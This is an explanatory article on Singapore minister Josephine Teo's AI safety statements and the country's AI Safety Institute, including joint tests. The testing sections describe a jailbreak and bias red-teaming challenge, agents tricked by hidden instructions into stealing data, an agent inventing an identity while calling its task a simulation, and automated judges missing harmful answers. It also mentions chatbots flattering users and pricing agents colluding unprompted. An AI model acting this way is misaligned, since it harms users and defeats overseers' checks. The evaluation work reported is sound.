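# Josephine Teo's public statements on AI safety and Singapore's AI Safety Institute

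## The first case for the institute, to mid-2024

Josephine Teo is Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information and the government's main public voice on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The Singapore AI Safety Institute is the national body for researching AI safety and testing AI systems. The government established it in May 2024 by giving an existing university research centre that role. Nine days later, Teo explained in a speech how the institute fit into government policy. Singapore had no general AI law at the time, and her reasons for not wanting one yet were closely tied to her reasons for wanting an institute.

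### The minister, the ministry and the centre

Teo took over the ministry on 15 May 2021, after three years as Minister for Manpower, according to Parliament of Singapore's *Mrs Josephine Teo*. She oversees digital development, cybersecurity, government communications and Smart Nation, the national digitalisation programme. Her ministry was the Ministry of Communications and Information until mid-2024, when it became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). MDDI (2024) told Parliament that it made the change because its digital work, including AI governance, had grown.

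The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is a statutory board under the ministry, meaning a public agency with its own legal standing. It promotes the digital industries and regulates telecommunications and media. It also writes most of the government's guidance on AI, which companies follow voluntarily. The most important is the Model AI Governance Framework, which dates from 2019.

Teo announced the Digital Trust Centre on 1 June 2022. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a state research funder, put S$50 million into it, and Nanyang Technological University hosts it, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). The centre works on "trust technologies", a term which covers both methods of analysing data without exposing it and methods of checking whether an AI system performs as it should. Its original tasks were to support university research,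 help firms turn that research into products, run a trial environment for data sharing, and train 100 researchers. Lam Kwok Yan, a computing professor at the university, is executive director of both the centre and the institute, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025).

### From Bletchley to Seoul

An AI safety institute is a publicly backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to test them better. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first one on 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It was to test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before and after release. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the risks it would consider ranged from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI.

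The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed Singapore among the institute's partners. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, joined the Bletchley summit by video and welcomed the institute's "cooperation with Singapore on safety testing", according to remarks published on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB). Teo attended in person, according to Indiplomacy.

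The second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries, including Singapore, and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). They backed efforts "to create or expand" AI safety institutes, and in an annex they stated their ambition to link these institutes in an international network. Members might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents and build evaluations together.

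On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries, again including Singapore, were more specific. In their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also wanted testing methods that take account of different cultures and languages, which later became the subject of much of the Singapore institute's work.

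Teo appears to have published no speech or statement from Seoul. *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Wong, the new prime minister, joined the leaders' session by video and that Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, represented the country in person. The Seoul texts are therefore commitments of her government, and evidence of her own views has to come from other sources.

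### The designation

IMDA made the Digital Trust Centre Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, the second day of the summit, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The UK government, a host of the summit, had already listed Singapore among the countries with an institute in its 21 May release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. IMDA had presumably made the decision, and told its partners, some time before the formal date.

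The government does not seem to have explained in public why it chose a university centre over a new agency. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* comes closest to giving a reason. In it, the agency expects the institute to fill gaps in global safety science by "leveraging Singapore's work in AI evaluation and testing". The practical advantages were probably that the centre already had money, a host and research under way, and that Singapore could enter the new network with a working body instead of a plan. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* groups Singapore with the European Union as places that repurposed existing bodies, whereas Britain and the United States built new ones.

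It was a modest start. On its page *About Us*, the Singapore AI Safety Institute mentions one source of money for the centre, the S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, and that grant also has to pay for work on data sharing. Britain gave its institute £100 million at the outset. The same page sets out who does what: IMDA is the responsible government agency, develops baseline policy and deals with foreign institutes, while the centre works with IMDA on the technical side. The institute is therefore closer to the ministry than its university address suggests. IMDA gave it four research areas:

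- methods for testing and evaluating AI models
- safe design, development and deployment
- "content assurance", which deals with the risks of AI-generated material
- governance and policy

In this work, the institute supplies evidence and does not license models or order developers to change them. IMDA and the ministry decide what to do with the evidence.

The early research plans focused mostly on everyday failures of AI. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* listed six projects at three Singaporean research bodies and matched each to the institute's work. The projects included testing for fairness, reducing hallucination (the confident output of false information) and preventing toxic images. The wider research topics included watermarks for AI-generated content and using one language model to attack another to find its weaknesses. The centre also mentioned possible failures of large companies'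 models that could affect national security and public safety. But no listed project dealt directly with weapons or with models that escape oversight, the two dangers that ministers had highlighted in Seoul.

### Three sets of tools

Teo explained the reasoning behind this on 31 May 2024, at the AI conference of Asia Tech x Singapore, an annual technology event. The *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* (2024) began with a worry she attributed to business, that more protection means less innovation. She answered that "good governance enables sustained innovation", and pointed out that Singapore had its Model AI Governance Framework before its first national AI strategy, and a testing toolkit before its own large language model. This is good evidence that the government took up governance early, but it doesn't show that governance then helped innovation,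 and she gave no figures for that.

She divided AI governance into three sets of tools: laws and regulations, research into risks and how to reduce them, and practical guidance with software for testing.

Teo said Singapore had passed laws on data protection, online falsehoods, cyber risks and online crime, and intended to introduce more on digital infrastructure, online harms and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). But it had "not introduced an overarching AI law" and had no immediate plans for one.

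Teo's first point was that existing rules already cover some of the harms. If someone spreads AI-generated fake news, the government can issue a correction notice when the public interest calls for it, however the item was made. If an employer uses a biased AI model in recruitment, the employer would be accountable under fair employment guidelines and a forthcoming workplace fairness law, just as it would be without AI. She added that many employers did not yet intend to use AI in hiring because they feared biased results.

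Her second reason was that amending an old law can be more efficient than writing a new one. Her example was "sextortion", in which someone threatens to distribute intimate images of a victim. A deepfake can cause the same distress as a real photograph, so when the government added a specific offence of sextortion to the Penal Code, it made the offence cover fabricated images too.

Teo then cautioned that dealing with the harmful effects of AI is one thing, but it is "quite another to prevent them from happening in the first place". Prevention, she said, requires proper design and other early measures. She compared this to road safety, where traffic rules, lights, speed limits, seatbelts and airbags work together to protect people. When manufacturers first sold cars to the masses, nobody understood all the risks or knew all the measures that could reduce them. People had to identify, develop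 and validate those measures, and she saw "no short-cut". She said that persisting with that work would give future AI laws a stronger basis in evidence.

Teo introduced the institute in the part of the speech about research. She first named several efforts to learn more about the technology: a 2023 government discussion paper on generative AI, an expert conference in Singapore, the interim international report on the safety of advanced AI by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his team, and a new centre in Singapore for research on online safety. She then said that the Digital Trust Centre had become the AI Safety Institute and would join an international network "working to address gaps in science behind the AI". Only two sentences were about the institute itself. Most of the explanation for it is in the argument just before them, that the government didn't know enough to write good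 preventive rules and would learn more through research bodies.

She spent more time on the practical tools. She called regulations "a necessary and insufficient response", because people can use a general-purpose technology in many settings and its developers cannot foresee them all. The companies that build applications and the people who use them also need help. The Model AI Governance Framework gives them a baseline of expected safeguards, and the government had just extended it to generative AI.

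AI Verify, the testing toolkit she had mentioned, lets companies run technical tests on their own AI systems. IMDA released an early version in 2022 after ten companies helped test it, and later made the code open. Teo called it "by no means a perfect tool" but thought it filled a gap between worrying about AI and doing something about it.

AI Verify was made for older kinds of AI, such as systems that score or classify. On the day of the speech, Teo launched Project Moonshot, a tool for testing generative AI, as an open beta. It combines benchmarking, in which a model is scored on its answers to a standard set of prompts, with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. It also recommends a baseline of tests, and it works on both the underlying models and the applications that companies build on them. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural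 World* (2026) gives an example of a problem Moonshot can find, an AI mathematics tutor that also answered science questions. Teo also announced that the foundation behind AI Verify would develop a common safety benchmark for language models with MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks.

### How far the argument reaches

Her case against a general AI law is strong for the examples she chose. Lying to the public, discriminating against job applicants and blackmailing people with intimate images were all familiar wrongs before AI. Legislators know how to describe them, and it makes little sense to write a separate rule for each technology that can be used to commit them. A hasty general law might also require companies to run tests that nobody had yet shown to work.

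All three remedies, however, apply only after the harm has started. A correction notice follows the falsehood, and a prosecutor can act on sextortion only once someone has made the threat. Bias in hiring is even harder to remedy, since a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked the candidates, and the law that Teo relied on here was not yet in force. Later in the same speech she praised XOPA.ai, a Singaporean start-up that sells AI for picking job applicants, and said it used AI Verify to make sure that its systems were "free from bias". No toolkit can establish that, because a fairness test shows only that a system met certain measures on certain data.

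Six months earlier, in her *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference* (2023), Teo had described research on lending decisions by the computer scientist Lydia Liu. The research found that common fairness criteria do not necessarily lead to fair outcomes over time.

The comparison with roads has a similar weakness. Societies learned about seatbelts and speed limits largely from accidents, which was tolerable because each crash did limited harm. Learning this way suits chatbots that give wrong answers. It suits the dangers in the Seoul ministerial statement badly, because a single successful biological attack could do great harm before anyone learned that a safeguard was missing. Teo mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control on 31 May. She also did not say how much evidence would justify a law, and members of Parliament later returned to that gap when they asked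 about binding rules.

At the December 2023 conference, Teo had warned that AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, might behave against the interests of human societies. "There is no reason why it cannot happen", she said, and if it did, AI might pose existential risks to the world. She also said that no country can keep the technology from crossing its borders. This makes shared research more pressing for a small state, which has to live with models that others build. Between December and May, her emphasis moved from what AI might eventually do to what Singapore could already test and regulate, though the May speech did not withdraw the earlier warning.

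### Open questions and public trust

The December conference is also the best guide to what the government thought it did not know. It was the first Singapore Conference on AI, and Teo described its purpose as learning to ask the right questions. Over three days 42 delegates from 16 countries wrote twelve of them, which the ministry published in MDDI's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023). Some were about using AI well, in education and in science for example, and others about data sharing, fair competition and disinformation. Four bear directly on safety policy:

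- how to ensure that AI systems are reliable and trustworthy
- how to elicit the values that AI should follow, and build them in
- how to mitigate catastrophic risks and ongoing harms, given that experts disagree about how severe and how likely they are
- how to establish methods for evaluating AI safety

The questions are the delegates' own, and the organisers noted in the foreword to Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023) that they do not necessarily represent the hosts' views. Teo still adopted them, telling her audience in May that they were "well worthy of our research emphasis". The institute's first research area, testing and evaluation, nearly restates the last question on the list above. None of its four areas matched the question about catastrophic risks as closely. Scientists who met in Singapore in April 2025 turned this sort of list into a much fuller research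 agenda, the Singapore Consensus.

In July 2024 Teo added an economic reason for safety work. In her *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Personal Data Protection Week* (2024), she said that unrepresentative data can make a model biased, and that a model trained on personal information may repeat it to strangers. If developers don't address such risks, she argued, people will find it hard to trust AI products. Support for innovation could then shrink, and might turn into a pushback that would "one day result in a standstill". She cited no case in which this had happened, so it is best read as a forecast. Her argument explains why a minister whose job includes promoting the digital economy would fund testing, since on this view safety work protects the industry as well as the public.

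She then said that IMDA would consult companies on safety guidelines for developers of generative AI models and for those who deploy applications. The guidelines would recommend that both groups tell users what data they had used, how testing had gone and which risks remained. They would also set out what to test before release, including hallucination, toxic statements and bias. She compared AI to household appliances, which carry a label to show that they have passed a test, and asked what a developer should have to test to earn such a label. Generative AI had no settled standard like those for appliances, and in January 2025 Teo still wrote in *AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World* (2025) that there were "no clear answers yet" about safety or the methods of ensuring it.

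## Research priorities and shared testing, November 2024 to September 2025

In May 2024 Teo had argued that good preventive rules would need more research, and a country of Singapore's size could hardly do that research alone. On 6 November 2024, in London, she signed a Memorandum of Cooperation on AI safety with Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary. According to MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), it covers four areas:

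- research into safer AI systems and the management of risk
- international norms, including safety standards and protocols
- information sharing
- joint frameworks for testing AI throughout its life cycle

The two countries' AI safety institutes are to do much of this work, cooperating more closely and sharing what they learn. Teo said that stronger institutes would help people and businesses to "confidently harness AI", repeating the argument she had made in July based on public trust. The ministry announced no budget, deadline or list of models to test.

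The two institutes were already working together. In October and November 2024 they and their American counterpart tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight Meta model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks, one of which covers fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that two of the benchmarks had probably become so easy that they no longer separated good models from better ones. The testers mainly wanted to learn how to run a test jointly.

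Leaders had proposed this network in Seoul. It dates from November 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, it has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and now concentrates on the science of evaluation. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) still used the new name when the Australian government updated it in June 2026. Singapore's institute kept "safety" in its name.

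### Three announcements in Paris

The third international AI summit, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Teo later remarked that the French hosts had wanted to focus less on safety and more on action. She still announced three safety projects there. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) describes them as a pilot for testing AI applications, a joint testing report with Japan, and a report on a red-teaming exercise.

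Teo told a panel there that trust is the foundation of widespread adoption. She said Singapore had to understand what people distrust about AI before it could earn their trust. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* gives bias and loss of control as her examples. She was "most encouraged" by the network of institutes because its members were acting jointly as well as "exchanging notes".

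Two of the three projects were about language. The ministry argued that because developers train and test models mostly in English, safeguards may have gaps in other languages. Teo said in July that Southeast Asia has more than 1,000 local languages, and that tools built on models trained mainly on Western, English text may not perform well enough there (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI*, 2025). The tests bear more directly on the ministry's argument, which is about safety, than on Teo's, which is more about quality than safety.

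### Red-teaming for cultural bias

IMDA ran the red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit testing organisation. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 54 experts from nine Asian countries tested four models in person on 5 November 2024, and more than 300 participants took part in an online round from 9 to 20 December. The "over 50" participants in MDDI's account of the Paris announcements covers only the in-person round, while the "over 350" in IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025) covers both.

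The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya, and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages. Participants wrote in English and in Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai or Vietnamese. Before the event, the experts listed the stereotypes that mattered most in their own countries, such as caste in India.

IMDA told participants in the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge to write as ordinary users with no bad intent, although red-teamers usually play attackers. In half a day they still collected 1,335 successful exploits, meaning prompts that drew a biased answer, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people or which Chinese city is the richest, were especially likely to draw biased answers. Gender bias made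 up the largest share of the exploits, at 26.1%.

The exercise is good evidence that such bias is easy to find, but its percentages are harder to interpret. Although 86.1% of the successful exploits needed only one prompt, the organisers had designed the scoring to encourage single prompts, which are easier to turn into a benchmark. Prompts in regional languages made up 69.4% of the successes, which IMDA took as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But this is a share of successes, not a failure rate, so it would be high even for a model with equally good safeguards in English and regional languages if participants wrote more prompts in their own language. IMDA also pointed out that participants' language skills had influenced the result.

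### The multilingual joint test

The "joint testing report with Japan" came from a larger network exercise that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led. The testers asked the same questions in each language, which allows a fairer comparison. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, which the Singapore institute first released in June 2025.

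The testers took 699 English prompts from three public datasets. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Members of the network translated them, in whole or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore's institute then used Moonshot, the testing tool Teo had launched in May 2024, to run them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

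Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not disclose which model was which. Rates of acceptable answers in other languages were generally slightly lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of it. The models did worst on jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 8% and the other by about 14%.

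The automated judge was less reliable than the small language gap might suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the judge had accepted the warning at the start of an answer that went on to give harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The answer included advice to consult a lawyer but also instructions for storing the sample. Such errors matter beyond this exercise because human review is slow and expensive, and large-scale testing depends on automated judges.

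Translating a prompt literally can also make it useless as a test. One prompt was meant to check whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, noted that this copyright had already expired in Canada.

Most of the results are based on a single run and a few reviewers per language. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the short version published for Paris, the network warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system is safe to release.

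*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the exercise as "extractive collaboration" because Singapore ran the models and built the tools, while Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers and had no documented right to repeat the evaluation. This criticism of who controlled the work seems fair for this test, although the members did discuss the categories of harm together. It is also awkward for Singapore, which wants countries that don't build the leading models to have a say.

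### Testing agents

The network's next exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents. Kenya had a larger part than before, contributing ten fraud tasks and their tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report both strands in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

In Singapore's part of the testing, testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The models could call simulated tools, for example to read a file or send money. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data. A third group was innocent but risky, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. Reviewers looked at every step the model took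 as well as its final answer.

One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Even the best results were lower than the weakest category in the earlier test of chat answers. Seah and colleagues caution that the two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only directional. A low pass rate does not always mean dangerous behaviour, because agents also failed if they refused an innocent task or, as often happened, could not work their tools.

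Incompetence could also make an agent look safer than it was. The Canadian reviewers found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, and attributed this to agents failing to carry out the harmful steps. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. If they are right, a good safety result in a less common language may not hold for the next model.

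Some agents also seemed to notice that the setting was artificial. One invented an identity for a US social security application while describing the task as a simulation. The automated judges did worse than before. Their verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office tested agents built on two open models with hacking puzzles, varying settings such as the agents' tools and processing limits. They found, for example, that agents solved almost no additional puzzles when the limit was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Seah and colleagues name Kenya, Canada and South Korea, but not Singapore, as contributors to the analysis of this part.

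### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The third Paris announcement was a pilot that matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI, or were about to, with 16 specialist testing firms. IMDA ran it with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries, including banking and healthcare.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* calls work on the safety of underlying models "necessary, but not sufficient". A hospital tolerates far fewer invented facts than an office helpdesk does, and an application that connects a model to databases and other software can fail in more places than the model alone. The pilot therefore required an outside firm to test the whole application.

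Most deployers cared about accuracy and robustness, the rules of their own industry, and harmful content. Testers rarely found standard benchmarks useful and usually had to build their own test data. They relied on human reviewers and language models to judge results, and many warned that the models' judgments need careful checking, much as the network had found. The AI Verify Foundation also advised testers to examine the intermediate steps inside an application, which it considered essential for agents.

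The pilot produced lessons about testing methods but no score for each application, so the public can't use it to judge how safe the 17 systems were. The deployers had also volunteered, which companies with poor controls are less likely to do. The pilot was more useful as a source of guidance. On 29 May 2025 IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) announced a draft Starter Kit, which advises companies on testing for hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, presented the results. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for common standards and for accreditation of testing firms. The government later took up accreditation.

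Discussing the pilot in the Fortune interview, Teo said that a company that says it uses AI responsibly has to explain what that means and how it has tested for it, and that the answer depends on the application. She accepted that no standards yet worked across countries, and said it was Singapore's "modest hope" to contribute to such standards.

### The April speech

Teo opened the second Singapore Conference on AI on 26 April 2025, a week before a general election. In her *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), she said that voters choose who will govern them, but "citizens do not get to make a similar choice" about how AI develops. She said they will live with the results "without much say over who shapes its trajectory".

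Teo answered that Singapore, as a nation, can still choose to prepare for AI, contribute to the work on it, and give governance as much priority as adoption. Hosting scientists and running tests may give a small government some influence over how others build AI, but Teo proposed no way for ordinary people to have a say.

She then said that AI differs from aviation, healthcare and finance, where Singapore has long set high standards, because the science of AI safety "is still in its early stages", which makes research critical. She added that important research often fails to reach policy discussions because the links between researchers and policymakers are too weak. She hoped the conference would help strengthen these links, and pointed to a meeting of digital ministers the following month.

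Advanced AI was more prominent here than in her May 2024 speech. She described systems that can plan, delegate and carry out complex tasks, and recalled conversations with scientists about frontier models becoming "less predictable, and harder to evaluate". She listed risks including job losses, deepfakes, scams and "unsettling questions" about whether AI will share human values, but did not mention weapons.

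### The Singapore Consensus

The conference led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for research on AI safety. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It also lists researchers from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, although China does not belong to the network of institutes. Staff of several safety institutes contributed too, including Lam Kwok Yan, the head of Singapore's. All of them contributed as individuals, and the document does not commit any government or company to anything.

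An eight-member committee, which included Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientists Dawn Song and Stuart Russell, wrote a draft from existing research agendas. The participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the committee revised it to reflect points of broad agreement. The revised version sorts the research into three areas.

**Risk assessment** estimates how severe and how likely a harm is. Research in this area includes better audits and benchmarks, more precise measurement, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it. It also includes "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI system's help.

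**Development** is about building systems that people can trust. Developers have to specify what they want a system to do, design it to do that, and verify that it does. Each step is hard. For example, a chatbot trained to win its users' approval may learn to flatter their opinions.

**Control** covers what happens after deployment: monitoring AI systems and intervening when they go wrong, tracking how AI spreads, and helping society withstand the changes it brings.

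Song and colleagues also looked for research that rivals would gain from sharing. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information. If a country discovers that a new model could help criminals around the world, it has good reason to warn others. Methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities are riskier to share, since people who want to misuse a model could use them too.

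The Consensus covers only technical research, not policy research. This limits how far it can build the link Teo wanted, because it sets out what scientists should study but not what a minister should require of companies in the meantime. It does describe her difficulty well. Song and colleagues write that early measures against a new risk may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but that waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce. Teo's case for research before regulation addresses the danger of acting too early but offers less against the danger of waiting too long.

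IMDA officials called the Consensus a "living document" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and scientists updated it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Frontier risks and the tests

Singapore's tests cover a small part of this agenda's first area, but they were well suited to everyday applications. A bank that wants a chatbot in Malay can learn from them that English results are a poor guide to Malay ones, that an automated judge may miss a harmful answer, and that an agent needs stricter checks than a chatbot.

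The joint tests are much less informative about the dangers that ministers had named in Seoul. Song and colleagues want researchers to assess whether models can help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and whether they can evade oversight or acquire money and computing power on their own. None of the exercises that Singapore led tested for any of this. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were also not among the most capable models of early 2025. When the network published the multilingual results, it listed national security risks for which testing across languages matters, including chemical and biological capabilities, but cybersecurity was the only one of these it had tested.

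The language work could still be useful there. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but not in Telugu, an attacker could get that help by translating the request. The weak results on jailbreaking make such a gap plausible, but prompts about piracy and tax evasion are not enough to establish it. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, cites Singapore's exercises and concludes that more work remains on how cultural weaknesses affect cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

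### Between larger powers

In her *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025* on 28 May 2025, Teo said that countries are "not in a race against each other" but against people who abuse AI and "powerful incentives to take excessive risks". She said that the Consensus would be the basis for the ministers' discussion that afternoon, and that Singapore's institute would work more closely with France. IMDA had also matched its AI Verify testing framework to the one published by the US standards agency, NIST, so that companies working in both countries could meet their obligations more easily.

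In July the Fortune interviewer asked whether Singapore could stay unaligned as relations between the United States and China worsened. Teo replied that Singapore acts in its own interests and engages with all countries. She said Singapore and the United States compare ways of assessing risk, while Singapore can learn from China how a broad industrial base applies AI. In April she had listed AI safety as a focus of Singapore's 2024 digital dialogue with China, but she did not mention it here. The US government had barred some of its agencies from using the Chinese model DeepSeek. Teo said each organisation should decide for itself whether to use the model, weighing performance, security and resilience.

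Singapore more often offers help when it works with smaller countries. It had worked with Rwanda to write an AI playbook for small states, and on 26 September 2025 Teo told a United Nations meeting that Singapore would launch the Singapore Digital Gateway to make its frameworks and playbooks available worldwide. In her *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* (2025), she welcomed the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and called for a "robust, science-based approach". Singapore's frameworks and playbooks mostly help organisations that adopt AI. They do not bind the American and Chinese companies that train frontier models, and Teo did not ask the UN for rules to bind those companies.

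## AI agents, cyberattacks and binding rules, October 2025 to August 2026

In October 2025 Andre Low, a member of Parliament, asked for the government's specific plan to regulate AI agents that act on their own and show "unforeseen emergent behaviours". He also asked whether it would include legal powers over what AI does as well as what it generates. MDDI (2025) replied in writing on 14 October that many risks of agents "are extensions of existing challenges", so existing rules apply to them. The ministry listed laws on personal data, workplace fairness and broadcasting, and guidelines for healthcare, finance and legal services. It was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to more autonomous systems, and GovTech, the government's technology agency, was trying out agents in public services.

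Teo had argued against a general AI law in 2024 on much the same grounds. That reasoning holds for an agent that leaks customer records, because data protection law covers the leak whatever caused it. But Low had asked about behaviour that nobody foresaw, and the ministry did not address that part of his question. It announced no new law for agents and did not say what would lead to one. Over the next nine months, Teo came to describe the risks of agents as new and poorly understood, but the ministry's answers about regulation hardly changed.

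### The framework for agents

Teo launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. IMDA wrote the voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA was also preparing guidelines for testing agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

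Teo admitted the framework was "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like it to be". In The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents*, she said it was better to state some expectations than none while organisations were still designing their systems. She also wanted foreign providers to know what Singapore expected of them. A day earlier, she had advised starting with uses that are "not very high risk".

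Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) came out on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An organisation should then judge how much damage an error would do and how likely one is. An agent that can only read a database can do less damage than one that can change it. Errors are more likely if the task is complex or the agent reads untrusted material from the web. The main safeguards are:

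- Give each agent only the tools and data its task requires. Enforce this through access controls where possible, because an agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt.
- Give each agent its own verifiable identity, linked to a responsible person or department, and no more permissions than the person it acts for.
- Require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as payments and permanent deletions, and for unusual behaviour.
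- Test agents before deployment, introduce them gradually and keep monitoring them.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how practical human review would be. An agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

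IMDA recognises that human approval is the weakest of these safeguards. People cannot watch every step of every agent, and they tend to trust a system that has worked well before. The new version therefore suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, because a reviewer who approves everything within seconds is probably not checking much.

IMDA calls the risks of agents "familiar", much as the ministry had in October, but version 1.5 adds a section on risks that arise when agents interact. For example, pricing agents at rival firms might settle on higher prices without being told to collude. Testing each agent alone may not reveal such behaviour, and IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far these risks differ in kind from older ones. The framework also has little influence over the companies that train the underlying models. A bank can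 restrict what an agent can access, but it usually cannot inspect how the developer trained the underlying model.

### Three sessions in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026, Teo spoke at three sessions of the New Delhi AI summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. At one of them, held by the non-profit Partnership on AI, she remarked that agents had barely been discussed in Paris a year earlier. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Preparing to Monitor the Impacts*, Teo (2026) argued that autonomy makes agents useful but "also introduces new risk", since a malfunction can do more harm when people supervise less. She called for a shift from "reactive regulation" to "proactive preparation".

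The government would start with its own use of agents. It was testing them with Google in a sandbox, a controlled trial environment, and Teo thought it would have little credibility in governing agents if it could not use them safely. She then named three parts of a system for assuring others that agents are safe: testing methods that examine an agent's intermediate steps as well as its output, standards that define what is good enough, and independent firms that verify developers' claims. Singapore has since proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, which is expected to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

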